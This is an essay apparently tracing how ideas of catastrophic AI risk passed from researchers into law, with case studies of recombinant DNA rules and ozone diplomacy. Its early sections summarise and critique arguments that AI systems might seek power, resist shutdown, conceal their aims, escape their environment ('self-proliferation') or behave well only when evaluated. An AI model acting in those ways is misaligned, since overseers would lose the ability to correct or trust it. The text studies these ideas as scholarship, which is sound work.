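# How ideas about catastrophic AI risk travel from researchers into legislation

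## The ideas, the people and the theories of how experts shape law

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an artificial intelligence system will cause, or help someone cause, very large harm short of human extinction. US laws and bills quantify this harm in casualties or dollars of damage. Existential risk is the graver possibility that humanity will die out or permanently lose its prospects. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models (those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks). Twenty years ago, hardly anyone outside a few mailing lists and small institutes connected such dangers with AI. Since 2023, legislators and officials in Europe, the United States and China have written versions of the idea into statutes, bills and codes.

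In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that as machines became more efficient, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". After 2000, a small group of writers developed this worry into reasoned arguments. In the early 2020s, a group that included some of the same people turned those arguments into proposals that legislative drafters could use.

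### Misuse and loss of control

The misuse argument is that AI could let many more people attempt mass killing. Developers train general-purpose models on very broad data, and the models pick up skills that nobody intended. Some could be dangerous, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into computer networks, and a model with such skills might let an untrained person do what used to take a team of specialists. The developer can try to block such uses, but users find ways around the safeguards, and once somebody has published or stolen the model itself, nobody can recall it.

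Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, put this case to policymakers. One of their examples is a drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules. The example is less apt than it looks, because the system was narrow and their proposal leaves narrow systems to other laws. Carrying out an attack also takes much more than a recipe for a weapon, and Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, concede in a footnote that even well-resourced terrorist groups intent on extreme harm often fail.

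The second argument needs no malicious user. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user, and the case for expecting it owes most to two authors: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2012 paper and the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019). In outline it runs:

1. Nobody can write down exactly what people value, so developers train systems on a stand-in for it.
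2. The stand-in and the real aim come apart. One experimental agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head.
3. Whatever a system's final goal, certain intermediate ones help: money, computing power, not being switched off. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.
4. A capable system with the wrong goal therefore has reason to gather power, resist correction and conceal what it is doing.
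5. Past some level of capability, people can no longer take control back.

Russell and Bostrom each describe a machine that harms people without hating them. In Russell's example, a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives every living person tumours to have enough subjects for its trials. In Bostrom's, a machine that makes paperclips consumes everything, including people, to make more.

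### From books to policy papers

The footnotes of the 2023 papers show part of how these ideas travelled. Anderljung and colleagues list evading human control among the dangerous capabilities of future models, citing Russell's book and a long report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which builds on Bostrom's idea of convergence. The passage therefore draws on Russell directly and on Bostrom through Carlsmith. The claim has also become milder. They write that it is unclear whether models will tend towards deceiving their users, but that it "seems rash to dismiss the possibility".

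The scale of the feared harm shrank too. Bostrom wrote about the whole human future, while Anderljung and colleagues write about severe risks to public safety. Shevlane and colleagues define an extreme risk as one that could cause tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to the social and political order. Officials who deal with dams or aircraft can work with harms of that size, and readers can accept these definitions without holding any view about extinction.

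Shevlane and colleagues' main contribution was a method for testing models with two kinds of evaluation. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. They list nine such capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes its local environment and pays for its own computing. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model tends to use such capabilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown. As a rule of thumb, they would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* that somebody misuses it or that its goals are wrong. This rule appeals to lawmakers because it lets a regulator act on a test result without settling the contested question of how likely a model is to act against people.

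Anderljung and colleagues proposed three legal mechanisms: processes for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing (registration, reporting, protection for whistleblowers), and means of enforcement that could go as far as licensing. The standards would require risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts, monitoring after release, and a fixed protocol for deciding what a developer may do with a model, based on its assessed risk. Companies and legislators now use the term "frontier safety framework" for a developer's written plan to find and reduce severe risks from its models.

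Such rules must define which models they cover. "Frontier" models are among the most capable of their time, but capability is hard to know before a model is built. An appendix to the paper therefore considers training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Legal duties would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. The paper's example is 10^26 FLOP, which would have cost around $100 million or more, based on public price estimates. Developers can calculate a model's training compute in advance, and those who can afford that much computing can afford to comply. However, better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold catches fewer of the dangerous models each year. The paper suggests lowering the threshold over time as one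 remedy. It presents 10^26 FLOP as an option and makes no definite recommendation.

Seven people are named as authors on both papers. Together, the two author lists include staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as from universities and think tanks. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warn that rules which draw on industry expertise may favour industry.

### An open letter and a single sentence

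Two public appeals carried the arguments to people who do not read policy papers. One of them was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from advanced technology. Its signatories included the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award. They called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. The institute soon had to clarify, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that it did not want a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market.

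The second appeal, on 30 May, was a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among the signatories Bengio, his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept the statement short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, which they had found hard to do.

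The March signatories had demanded a specific action that would have cost the leading AI companies money. The May signatories named a danger but proposed no remedy, so the heads of those companies could sign. Legislators who wanted to act on the May appeal had to look elsewhere for the content of a law, and the policy papers of that spring and summer offered some.

### The people and the money

Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the movement to two institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the first, later known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 to speed up the arrival of machines more capable than people at any mental task. By 2005 its staff feared that such a machine might wipe out humanity, and they turned to preventing that. Bostrom founded the second, the Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford. A subculture of self-described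 rationalists, who met on the blog LessWrong, grew around the two institutes. So did effective altruism, from the early 2010s, a movement that tries to calculate where money and careers do the most good.

Large donations followed. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. The foundation Open Philanthropy began an AI risk programme the next year and had granted $330 million by 2023. Its later grants also reached policy staff in government. The people who warned about advanced AI and the people who built it were never separate groups. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first investor, Peter Thiel. Dario Amodei led safety work at OpenAI before leaving to start a competitor, Anthropic.

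In work published in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four Princeton colleagues studied this network as a culture with its own ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, they located it in four places: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy launched a contest on when transformative AI might arrive and how catastrophic it could be, and received 135 entries. On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described recruits from computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy who read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*. She said they went on to set up their own think tanks and polling organisations, and sent the resulting figures to journalists and policymakers.

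Ahmed is a critic who regards many of the fears as speculative. Campos and Schiff are more sympathetic, but both accounts agree that the early community was small, the sums of money were large and the ties to industry were close. Campos and Schiff also report a criticism that only a minority of people at the two founding institutes had a technical background in AI. This made Hinton's and Bengio's signatures valuable in 2023, because nobody could say they lacked that background.

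### Whether the argument can bear the weight

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the politics has gone further than the reasoning supports. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) considers Carlsmith's version of the loss-of-control argument. According to this argument, by 2070 people will be able to build powerful goal-directed systems and will have strong incentives to do so; safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy; some of the unsafe ones will seek power over people; the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power; and that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

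Thorstad disputes the middle of the argument. The claim that power would help an agent reach many goals is different from the claim that many agents will pursue power, and the claim that they will pursue it until they permanently disempower humanity is much stronger than either. More money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad cares about other things too. The usual examples of AI goals going wrong, including the bucket over the head, come from very simple systems. When Thorstad gave the language model GPT-4o the single goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

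Thorstad finds the mathematical versions no more convincing. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that most ways of shuffling rewards among the possible states of a simple world favour actions that keep options open. Shutdown leads to no other state, so most of these arrangements favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies that training does not assign rewards at random. One could also replace the single "off" state with a large, harmless network of states that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would then prefer to enter that network, and the danger would be easy to remove. Thorstad concludes that international concern on the present scale needs "a correspondingly strong argument" and does not yet have one.

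Defenders can respond by shifting the burden of proof. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), which is not a reply to Thorstad, argues that where a failure would be irreversible and letting it happen as a test would be unethical, those who call a system safe must supply the evidence. By that standard, a gap in the argument for catastrophe does not justify proceeding. Navaie also points to research on models that appear to behave well because they are being evaluated. This weakens the GPT-4o example, because a right answer in conversation shows that the model knows the answer, but the dispute is about how a more capable system would act.

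The reply has limits because irreversible harms are easy to imagine, and shifting the burden of proof for every one of them would stop most things. A harm therefore has to be shown to be plausible first, which is what Thorstad is asking for. Navaie's own pilot survey of ten alignment papers found none that cited independent verification of its central claim. The sample is very small and only one person coded it, but the result is awkward for a field that demands strict proof from others.

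Thorstad's criticism does not affect the misuse argument, because a duty to test whether a model helps people make pathogens does not depend on instrumental convergence. Provisions on loss of control do depend on some version of instrumental convergence, but a law aimed at harms well short of human disempowerment can rely on a weaker version than Carlsmith's.

### Three accounts of how experts matter

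Whether the arguments are sound and whether they moved anyone are separate matters, and political scientists have mostly studied the second. Peter Haas, who developed the idea partly through work on the ozone negotiations, used the term epistemic community for a network of recognised experts with four things in common: beliefs about what causes what, values, standards of evidence, and a policy aim. On this account officials facing a technical problem they do not understand turn to such a network, and its view of the problem becomes theirs. Mai'a Cross later set out when this works. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, lists Cross's five conditions and applies them to AI:

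- The issue is uncertain and politically salient. Belfield judged that AI qualified and would stay technically complex.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them. Belfield found the access good, in companies and governments alike.
- The field is coherent, with respected numbers, technical systems at its centre, and aims that fit existing institutions. Belfield pointed to measurements of bias and error in AI systems.
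- The experts step in early, or while the work is still technocratic. Campaigns from 2015 onwards had helped set the terms of debate.
- They are credible, and more united and certain than their rivals. Belfield thought this held so far and might not last.

Belfield was writing about AI researchers and technology workers in general, including Google staff who protested against a military contract, and was a member of the Cambridge centre for existential risk, so the verdict is an insider's. The third condition looks much weaker for catastrophic risk alone, because researchers have no record of extinctions to count as they can count a face-recognition system's wrongful matches. The fifth is also doubtful, because researchers who study bias and discrimination form a distinct community with other priorities. Campos and Schiff also describe a disagreement among those who do fear catastrophe over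 whether safety-minded companies reduce the danger or hasten it.

If Haas is right, legal texts should follow the experts' shared causal claims most closely when officials were uncertain, the subject was technical and policymaking was at an early stage. A text that adopts contested claims while the experts are openly split would count against the theory, as would a united, well-connected group that gets none of its claims into law.

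John Kingdon, who studied agenda-setting in Washington in the 1980s, gave experts less weight and timing more. He described three streams that are mostly independent: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists keep in circulation, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and changes of government. Occasionally they meet in a policy window, a short period when a problem, a solution and political will coincide. A policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time, money or reputation in a proposal, then attaches it to the problem of the day. If Kingdon is right, lawmaking should come in sudden bursts after a shock, and the content of the laws should be older than the event that prompted them. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the obvious candidate for a shock. Steady adoption without a window would count against the theory, as would a failure to pass anything when a window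 was wide open and a finished proposal and a skilled advocate were available.

In Paul Sabatier's rival account, officials, researchers, campaigners and firms form advocacy coalitions, lasting alliances held together by shared beliefs, which fight over a subject for a decade or more. Members readily compromise on details but almost never on basic convictions, and they use expert findings largely to argue for positions they already hold. Policy shifts when an outside event or a change of government alters the balance of power between the coalitions. If Sabatier is right, the same allies and opponents should appear from one bill to the next, and compromises should leave each side's core beliefs intact. Evidence that persuaded opponents to change their basic position would count against the theory, as would alliances that dissolved after a single bill. Because the theory describes change over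 decades and AI legislation is recent, early cases can support or weaken it but can hardly settle whether it is right.

### Showing that an idea reached a text

All three accounts depend on being able to tell when experts have influenced a law. Four kinds of evidence are relevant, but each is weak on its own.

Matching wording is the most concrete evidence of influence. A statute's threshold of 10^26 operations may well come from Anderljung and colleagues' appendix, but 10^26 is a round figure, and two drafters who each wanted a threshold above the models of 2023 might both have picked it. General phrases are much weaker evidence. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, took a US Senate roadmap's section on safeguarding against AI risks as a sign of the safety community's influence, but senators who had never heard of that community could have written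 such a heading.

Timing can rule out a source, since drafters cannot borrow from a paper that does not yet exist, but it is weak evidence that they used one. The pause letter, Hinton's resignation from Google, the extinction statement and both policy papers all came between March and July 2023, while ChatGPT was in the news. Anything officials did that autumn came after all of these, so timing alone cannot show which of them influenced it.

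Insiders know who sent which draft to whom, but they also have reasons to slant their accounts. An advocate with donors to satisfy may exaggerate their influence, and an official who wants to look independent may understate it. Testimony is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest, or when people on opposite sides give the same account.

The last kind of evidence is an estimate of what the law would probably have contained without the experts. Earlier drafts help, and so do similar places where the experts had no access, but nobody can test the estimate directly. Campos and Schiff show how far informed people can differ over such estimates. Some critics hold that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI sped up the race to build powerful AI, while others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant won safety concerns a hearing.

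A claim of influence is strong when it is supported by a distinctive phrase, a plausible date, testimony from more than one side and an earlier draft that differs from the final text. It should be treated as weaker for each of these that is missing. Each of the eight AI cases, from Brussels to Beijing, therefore covers who carried the idea, how it travelled, what changed or dropped out on the way, and which words of the final text can be traced back to it.

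## Recombinant DNA: scientists' warnings and the laws that never passed, 1973 to 1978

Nearly fifty years before the AI cases, molecular biologists warned that some of their own experiments might endanger the public. Within three years the United States had national safety rules, which biologists had largely designed. Congress also responded to the warning with bills, but some of the same biologists then worked to stop them, and none became law.

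Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 they could cut DNA with an enzyme, join the pieces and put the result into a bacterium, which copied the foreign genes as it multiplied. The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Biologists feared that a strain carrying, for example, a cancer gene from a virus might escape and spread among people.

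The first objection, in 1971, was to an experiment that nobody had yet done. The historian Doogab Yi recounts the episode in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). Janet Mertz, a doctoral student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to protest, and Berg shelved the experiment.

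### From a conference vote to a moratorium

In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire, that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to put the hazards on the programme, though only half a day of the meeting remained. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), the participants still present took about half an hour to vote for an appeal to the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973) then asked for a committee to recommend "specific actions or guidelines should that seem necessary".

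The Academy gave the job to Berg, who gathered six colleagues for a day in April 1974. The resulting "Berg letter", *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July with eleven signatures, including Boyer's and Cohen's. The signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of such work, to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Scientists universally observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA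 Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The signatories asked colleagues to postpone worthwhile research, and some postponed their own, which makes their alarm more believable. But their interests were mixed. Cohen had reported the technique to Stanford's licensing office as an invention on 24 June, a month before the letter came out, and in November the university applied for a patent naming him and Boyer as inventors. Yi reports that Cohen maintained he would not profit personally.

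### Asilomar

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg drew up the final guest list. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

For most of three days the biologists gave technical talks and argued over draft rules. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the pause lifted without the strict categories that one working group proposed. On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, and described what a court might do to a laboratory that had let something escape. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the later controversy, thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. Shortly before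 lunch on the last day, the participants approved it with four or five votes against, including Watson's and Cohen's.

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) made it their central rule that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and wanted standards to be strict at first and change as knowledge improved. They wanted a few experiments deferred, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and of toxin genes.

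The NIH's new advisory committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference and adopted the conference statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The scientists' influence on these rules is unusually easy to trace. The signatories of the Berg letter had requested such a committee, and Fredrickson identifies a working-group report from Asilomar as the template for its later recommendations. The scientists were what Peter Haas calls an epistemic community, and they had supplied both the definition of the problem and the policy.

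### How the guidelines worked

Fredrickson issued the NIH guidelines on 23 June 1976. For each type of experiment they specified a level of physical containment, which kept organisms inside the laboratory, and a level of biological containment, which made them unlikely to survive outside it. The National Library of Medicine describes the levels as follows:

- P1 meant ordinary good practice in microbiology.
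- P2 added a few precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets.
- P3 required negative air pressure, so that air flowed into the laboratory and not out.
- P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the deadliest known germs.
- EK1 meant using K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to colonise the human bowel.
- EK2 meant a weakened K-12, of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.
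- EK3 meant an EK2 strain whose safety researchers had checked by feeding it to animals.

The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law because scientists would accept them more readily and the NIH could revise them faster, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

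Companies that took no NIH money could not lose a grant for ignoring the NIH guidelines. According to the Library's account, the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies made the few private laboratories comply. But Time's *Doomsday* (1977) still called industry laboratories "previously unregulated", and critics at the time complained of the same gap. Stanford offered a private substitute for regulation. Cohen said that the university would require companies licensing its patent to follow the guidelines.

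Grant-holders did not always obey either. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. Yi writes that the scientists discovered the breach on 4 February and carried on working with the clones. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* dates the discovery to 1 March and the destruction of the clones to 19 March. If Yi's date is right, the team knowingly kept the results of a forbidden experiment for weeks. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, avoided the problem by building genes artificially, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way.

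### Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, tried to stop the research at Harvard. "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein," he said. At the city council's request, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suspended P3 work while eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and let the research resume under rules that Time magazine judged only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

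After months of study, the Cambridge citizens' review ended close to the experts' position, though biologists had dreaded what local politicians might do. Other towns, including Berkeley and Princeton, followed with ordinances. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) also lists Maryland and New York as states that passed laws. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that New York's governor had vetoed a restrictive bill in the summer of 1977 after furious lobbying by biologists. Norton Zinder, another signatory of the Berg letter, was a leading lobbyist.

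### The bills in Congress

Senator Edward Kennedy held a first hearing two months after Asilomar. He complained that the scientists there "were making public policy" in private. His bill for a commission to study new biomedical science passed the Senate in May 1976 but not the House.

After the guidelines came out, members of Congress introduced many bills. Spivak and colleagues list 16 measures from 1977 and 1978 and count 14 distinct bills among them, all with Democratic sponsors. Cook-Deegan also counts 16, while the National Library of Medicine says "no fewer than twelve" between 1976 and 1979. Some would only have set up a study commission, while others would have licensed research and punished violations. Kennedy's S. 1217 was the most feared. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile article of the time, described a federal commission that would license research facilities.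 In March 1977 people in Washington assumed that some law would pass and argued only about its content.

Many researchers wanted a federal law at first. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that they urged Congress that spring to set uniform national rules for universities and industry. They worried mainly about a patchwork of local restrictions, and they hoped a federal law would preempt, or override, state and local laws on the same subject. The earliest and mildest bill, which Fredrickson's staff drafted, would have done this for a limited time. Kennedy's version gave them much less of what they wanted. Six of the eleven members of the national commission would be non-biologists, and scientists feared that towns would remain free to impose tighter limits or a ban.

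By then, some of the people who had first sounded the alarm were working intensively to head off the strictest provisions, according to the journalist Walter Sullivan in *Legislative the Laboratories*. Cohen actively opposed legislation. In the House, Harvard lobbied for a bill by Paul Rogers that would have strongly overridden local rules, but withdrew its support when an amendment weakened that language. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harley Staggers, a more senior Democrat, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a replacement.

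The scientists also had new evidence. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that there was no serious risk of K-12 turning into a dangerous gut pathogen. One of the Asilomar working groups had made similar calculations in 1975, but the conference participants had moved too fast to absorb them. Biologists then discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, now called introns, which bacteria cannot process, so a stray animal gene was unlikely to do anything in a bacterium.

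Some scientists were not reassured, so legislators who wanted to follow the experts had to choose which ones. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the NIH could not properly regulate research it also funded. Two eminent biologists, George Wald and Macfarlane Burnet, backed the Coalition for Responsible Genetics, which argued that commercial interests would undermine the guidelines.

Kennedy put off action in September 1977. The House effort lasted into 1978 and died in committee, partly because, according to Xconomy, the chairmen of the committee and the subcommittee disliked each other. Spivak and colleagues suggest that the promise of the technology, such as bacteria that make human insulin, may have outweighed the worries. But Genentech announced its insulin a year after Kennedy's retreat, which counts against this as a main cause. The Falmouth findings and the lobbying both came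 shortly before his retreat, and they strengthened each other because the lobbyists brought the findings to Congress as an argument. The existing guidelines probably also helped stop the bills, since a legislator could vote against one without leaving the research uncontrolled. The policy window had been open for about two years, and finished proposals were available.

### What Asilomar left out

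David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by excluding the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of the technique from discussion. The planners had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not. Biologists in the activist group Science for the People demanded public participation and a longer moratorium in an open letter, which the conference never formally discussed. The patent did not come up in the sessions either, although Berg knew of it and worried that publicity might derail the talks on safety. When one of Cohen's co-authors asked him about the patent at the meeting, Cohen refused to discuss it.

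Critics, including several historians whom Yi cites, conclude that a small group turned a question about power and values into one about laboratory practice, which only that group could answer. Baltimore argued that discussing the ethics and politics of altering people would obscure the technical discussion of hazards. The course of the meeting supports him, since the participants fought over even the narrow question until the lunch bell, and one protested that others had "prostituted" his working group's text. It seems unlikely that they could have settled eugenics in the same time.

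The defence of this narrow agenda works better for weapons than for ethics. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), so governments already had a treaty for addressing military use. There was no equivalent forum for the genetic engineering of people, which was what many outsiders had in mind. The history *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes *The New York Times* in 1975 linking the research to "armies of obedient slaves". Two years later, protesters at a National Academy of Sciences forum chanted "we will not be cloned". Narrowing the agenda helped biologists agree with one another, but the subjects they had set aside came up again in city councils and congressional hearings, where biologists no longer controlled the agenda.

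### When the people who warn also have a stake

The biologists' change of mind was probably sincere, and on the evidence it was right. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of research produced no new epidemic germ by accident. But the biologists had disliked legislation before they had the reassuring data. At Asilomar, two years before Falmouth, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg spoke of the "grave" danger that the recommendations might become law. Singer told California legislators in January 1977 that nobody had shown that the experiments could produce hazardous organisms. The Berg letter had said much the same in 1974, but had treated the lack of evidence as a reason to stop. From 1977 onwards the evidence and the biologists' own interests supported the same position, and an outsider could not easily tell which had persuaded them.

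This is only one case, but it suggests that experts who warn about their own field are likely to describe the danger in terms their own methods can handle, and to favour rules they can administer and revise. They may ask for a national law when the alternative is stricter local ones, then oppose it if it gives outsiders control. Their warnings can still be honest and lead to useful rules. In the 1970s the rules had force without a statute because one agency paid for most of the research. Where private investors fund the research, no agency has that leverage, and researchers can choose whether to follow voluntary rules.

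## Ozone and nanotechnology: one warning that became a treaty and one that faded

The biologists who warned about their own experiments in the 1970s largely wrote their own rules. The chemists who warned about the ozone layer could not, because the danger came from other people's products and no single country could remove it. Governments agreed on a treaty thirteen years after the chemists' warning. The engineers and writers who warned about self-replicating nanomachines got a hearing in Congress and a few lines in a statute, but those lines led to nothing.

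### From a hypothesis to an aerosol ban

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, partly because these compounds react with almost nothing. The independent scientist James Lovelock, who designed the instrument that could detect them in the air, assumed that they were harmless. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that their stability was the problem. CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone in two steps:

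Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer and crop damage.

Nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone caused by CFCs. The hypothesis got little publicity until a chemists' conference that September, but the response was then quick. NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* dates the first actions to about a year later, when Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American producer of aerosol cans, stopped using CFCs and Oregon banned CFC aerosols. A federal ban on non-essential aerosols followed in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. These governments acted on a calculation, but aerosols were an easy target because regulators considered spray cans a frivolous use of CFCs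 and other propellants were available.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, still denied that there was a problem. The market for other uses grew, and by 1984 American and world production had exceeded their pre-ban levels. The effects were hard to quantify. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, notes that at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 photochemical processes occur in the stratosphere, and that most models included no more than about 150 of them. The forecasts also depended on guesses about future sales. The projected harm to health was 90 per cent greater if emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent.

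### The hole and the treaty

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported large seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica that no model had predicted.

The US State Department set out its principles for a binding protocol in November 1986. In September 1987, in Montreal, governments agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs and to halve it by 1999, with ten years' grace for developing countries. They declared in the preamble of the Montreal Protocol that they were determined to take "precautionary measures". The measures were indeed precautionary, because scientists had not yet settled what caused the ozone hole. In October, after an expedition to Antarctica, the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told the Senate that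 there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial gases were largely responsible. In June 1990 ninety-three countries went much further and agreed to a ban.

### Experts, brokers or producers

Peter Haas used the ozone case to show what an epistemic community, a group of like-minded experts, can do. In his account, atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Their methods ranged from persuading individuals to gaining control of the channels through which decisions were made. Haas thinks their most important success was influencing the US government and DuPont, whose actions then changed the choices facing other governments and companies. His evidence comes from more than 35 interviews, held between 1988 and 1990 in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, and from files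 of the State Department and the UN Environment Programme.

The problem is deciding who counts as a member. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the people Haas had in mind, lists Molina, Rowland and Farman, but also John Negroponte and Richard Benedick of the State Department. Benedick was the chief American negotiator. If the community included people who made American policy, the claim that it influenced that policy is partly true by definition. Haas can answer that the scientists had first persuaded these officials, which would be the mechanism the theory describes. But the argument then depends on who believed what and when, and much of the evidence for that comes from interviews given after the treaty had become a celebrated success.

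In *Ozone Discourses*, Litfin (1994) gives the main role to "knowledge brokers", who interpreted the science for policymakers and chose how to frame it, and disputes the idea that scientists agreed and governments followed. According to *Science backs the politically correct*, India Environment Portal's review of the book, Litfin saw the competition between bodies of knowledge as the critical factor in the negotiations. The timing supports this view. In the summer of 1987, the same findings could justify either waiting for the results from Antarctica or acting before it was too late, and consensus on the chemistry could not settle which to do. The brokers asked policymakers to think in generations, which made delay look more harmful because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Haas also describes people who carried findings to officials, so the two accounts overlap a good deal, but they differ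 over whether the scientists' agreement or the brokers' framing persuaded policymakers.

A third explanation focuses on the producers. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, points out that ozone depletion, more than most environmental problems, had a technological solution, which gave the companies able to supply it a central role. DuPont published a new position in 1986, before the negotiations over a protocol began in earnest. American producers were already subject to an aerosol ban at home and had reason to want their foreign competitors under the same limits. But substitutes were not readily available, and as late as 1990 an article in *Science* was reporting "progress" in developing them. The prospect of selling substitutes may explain why DuPont stopped resisting limits on CFCs, but it does not explain why those limits were being considered at all.

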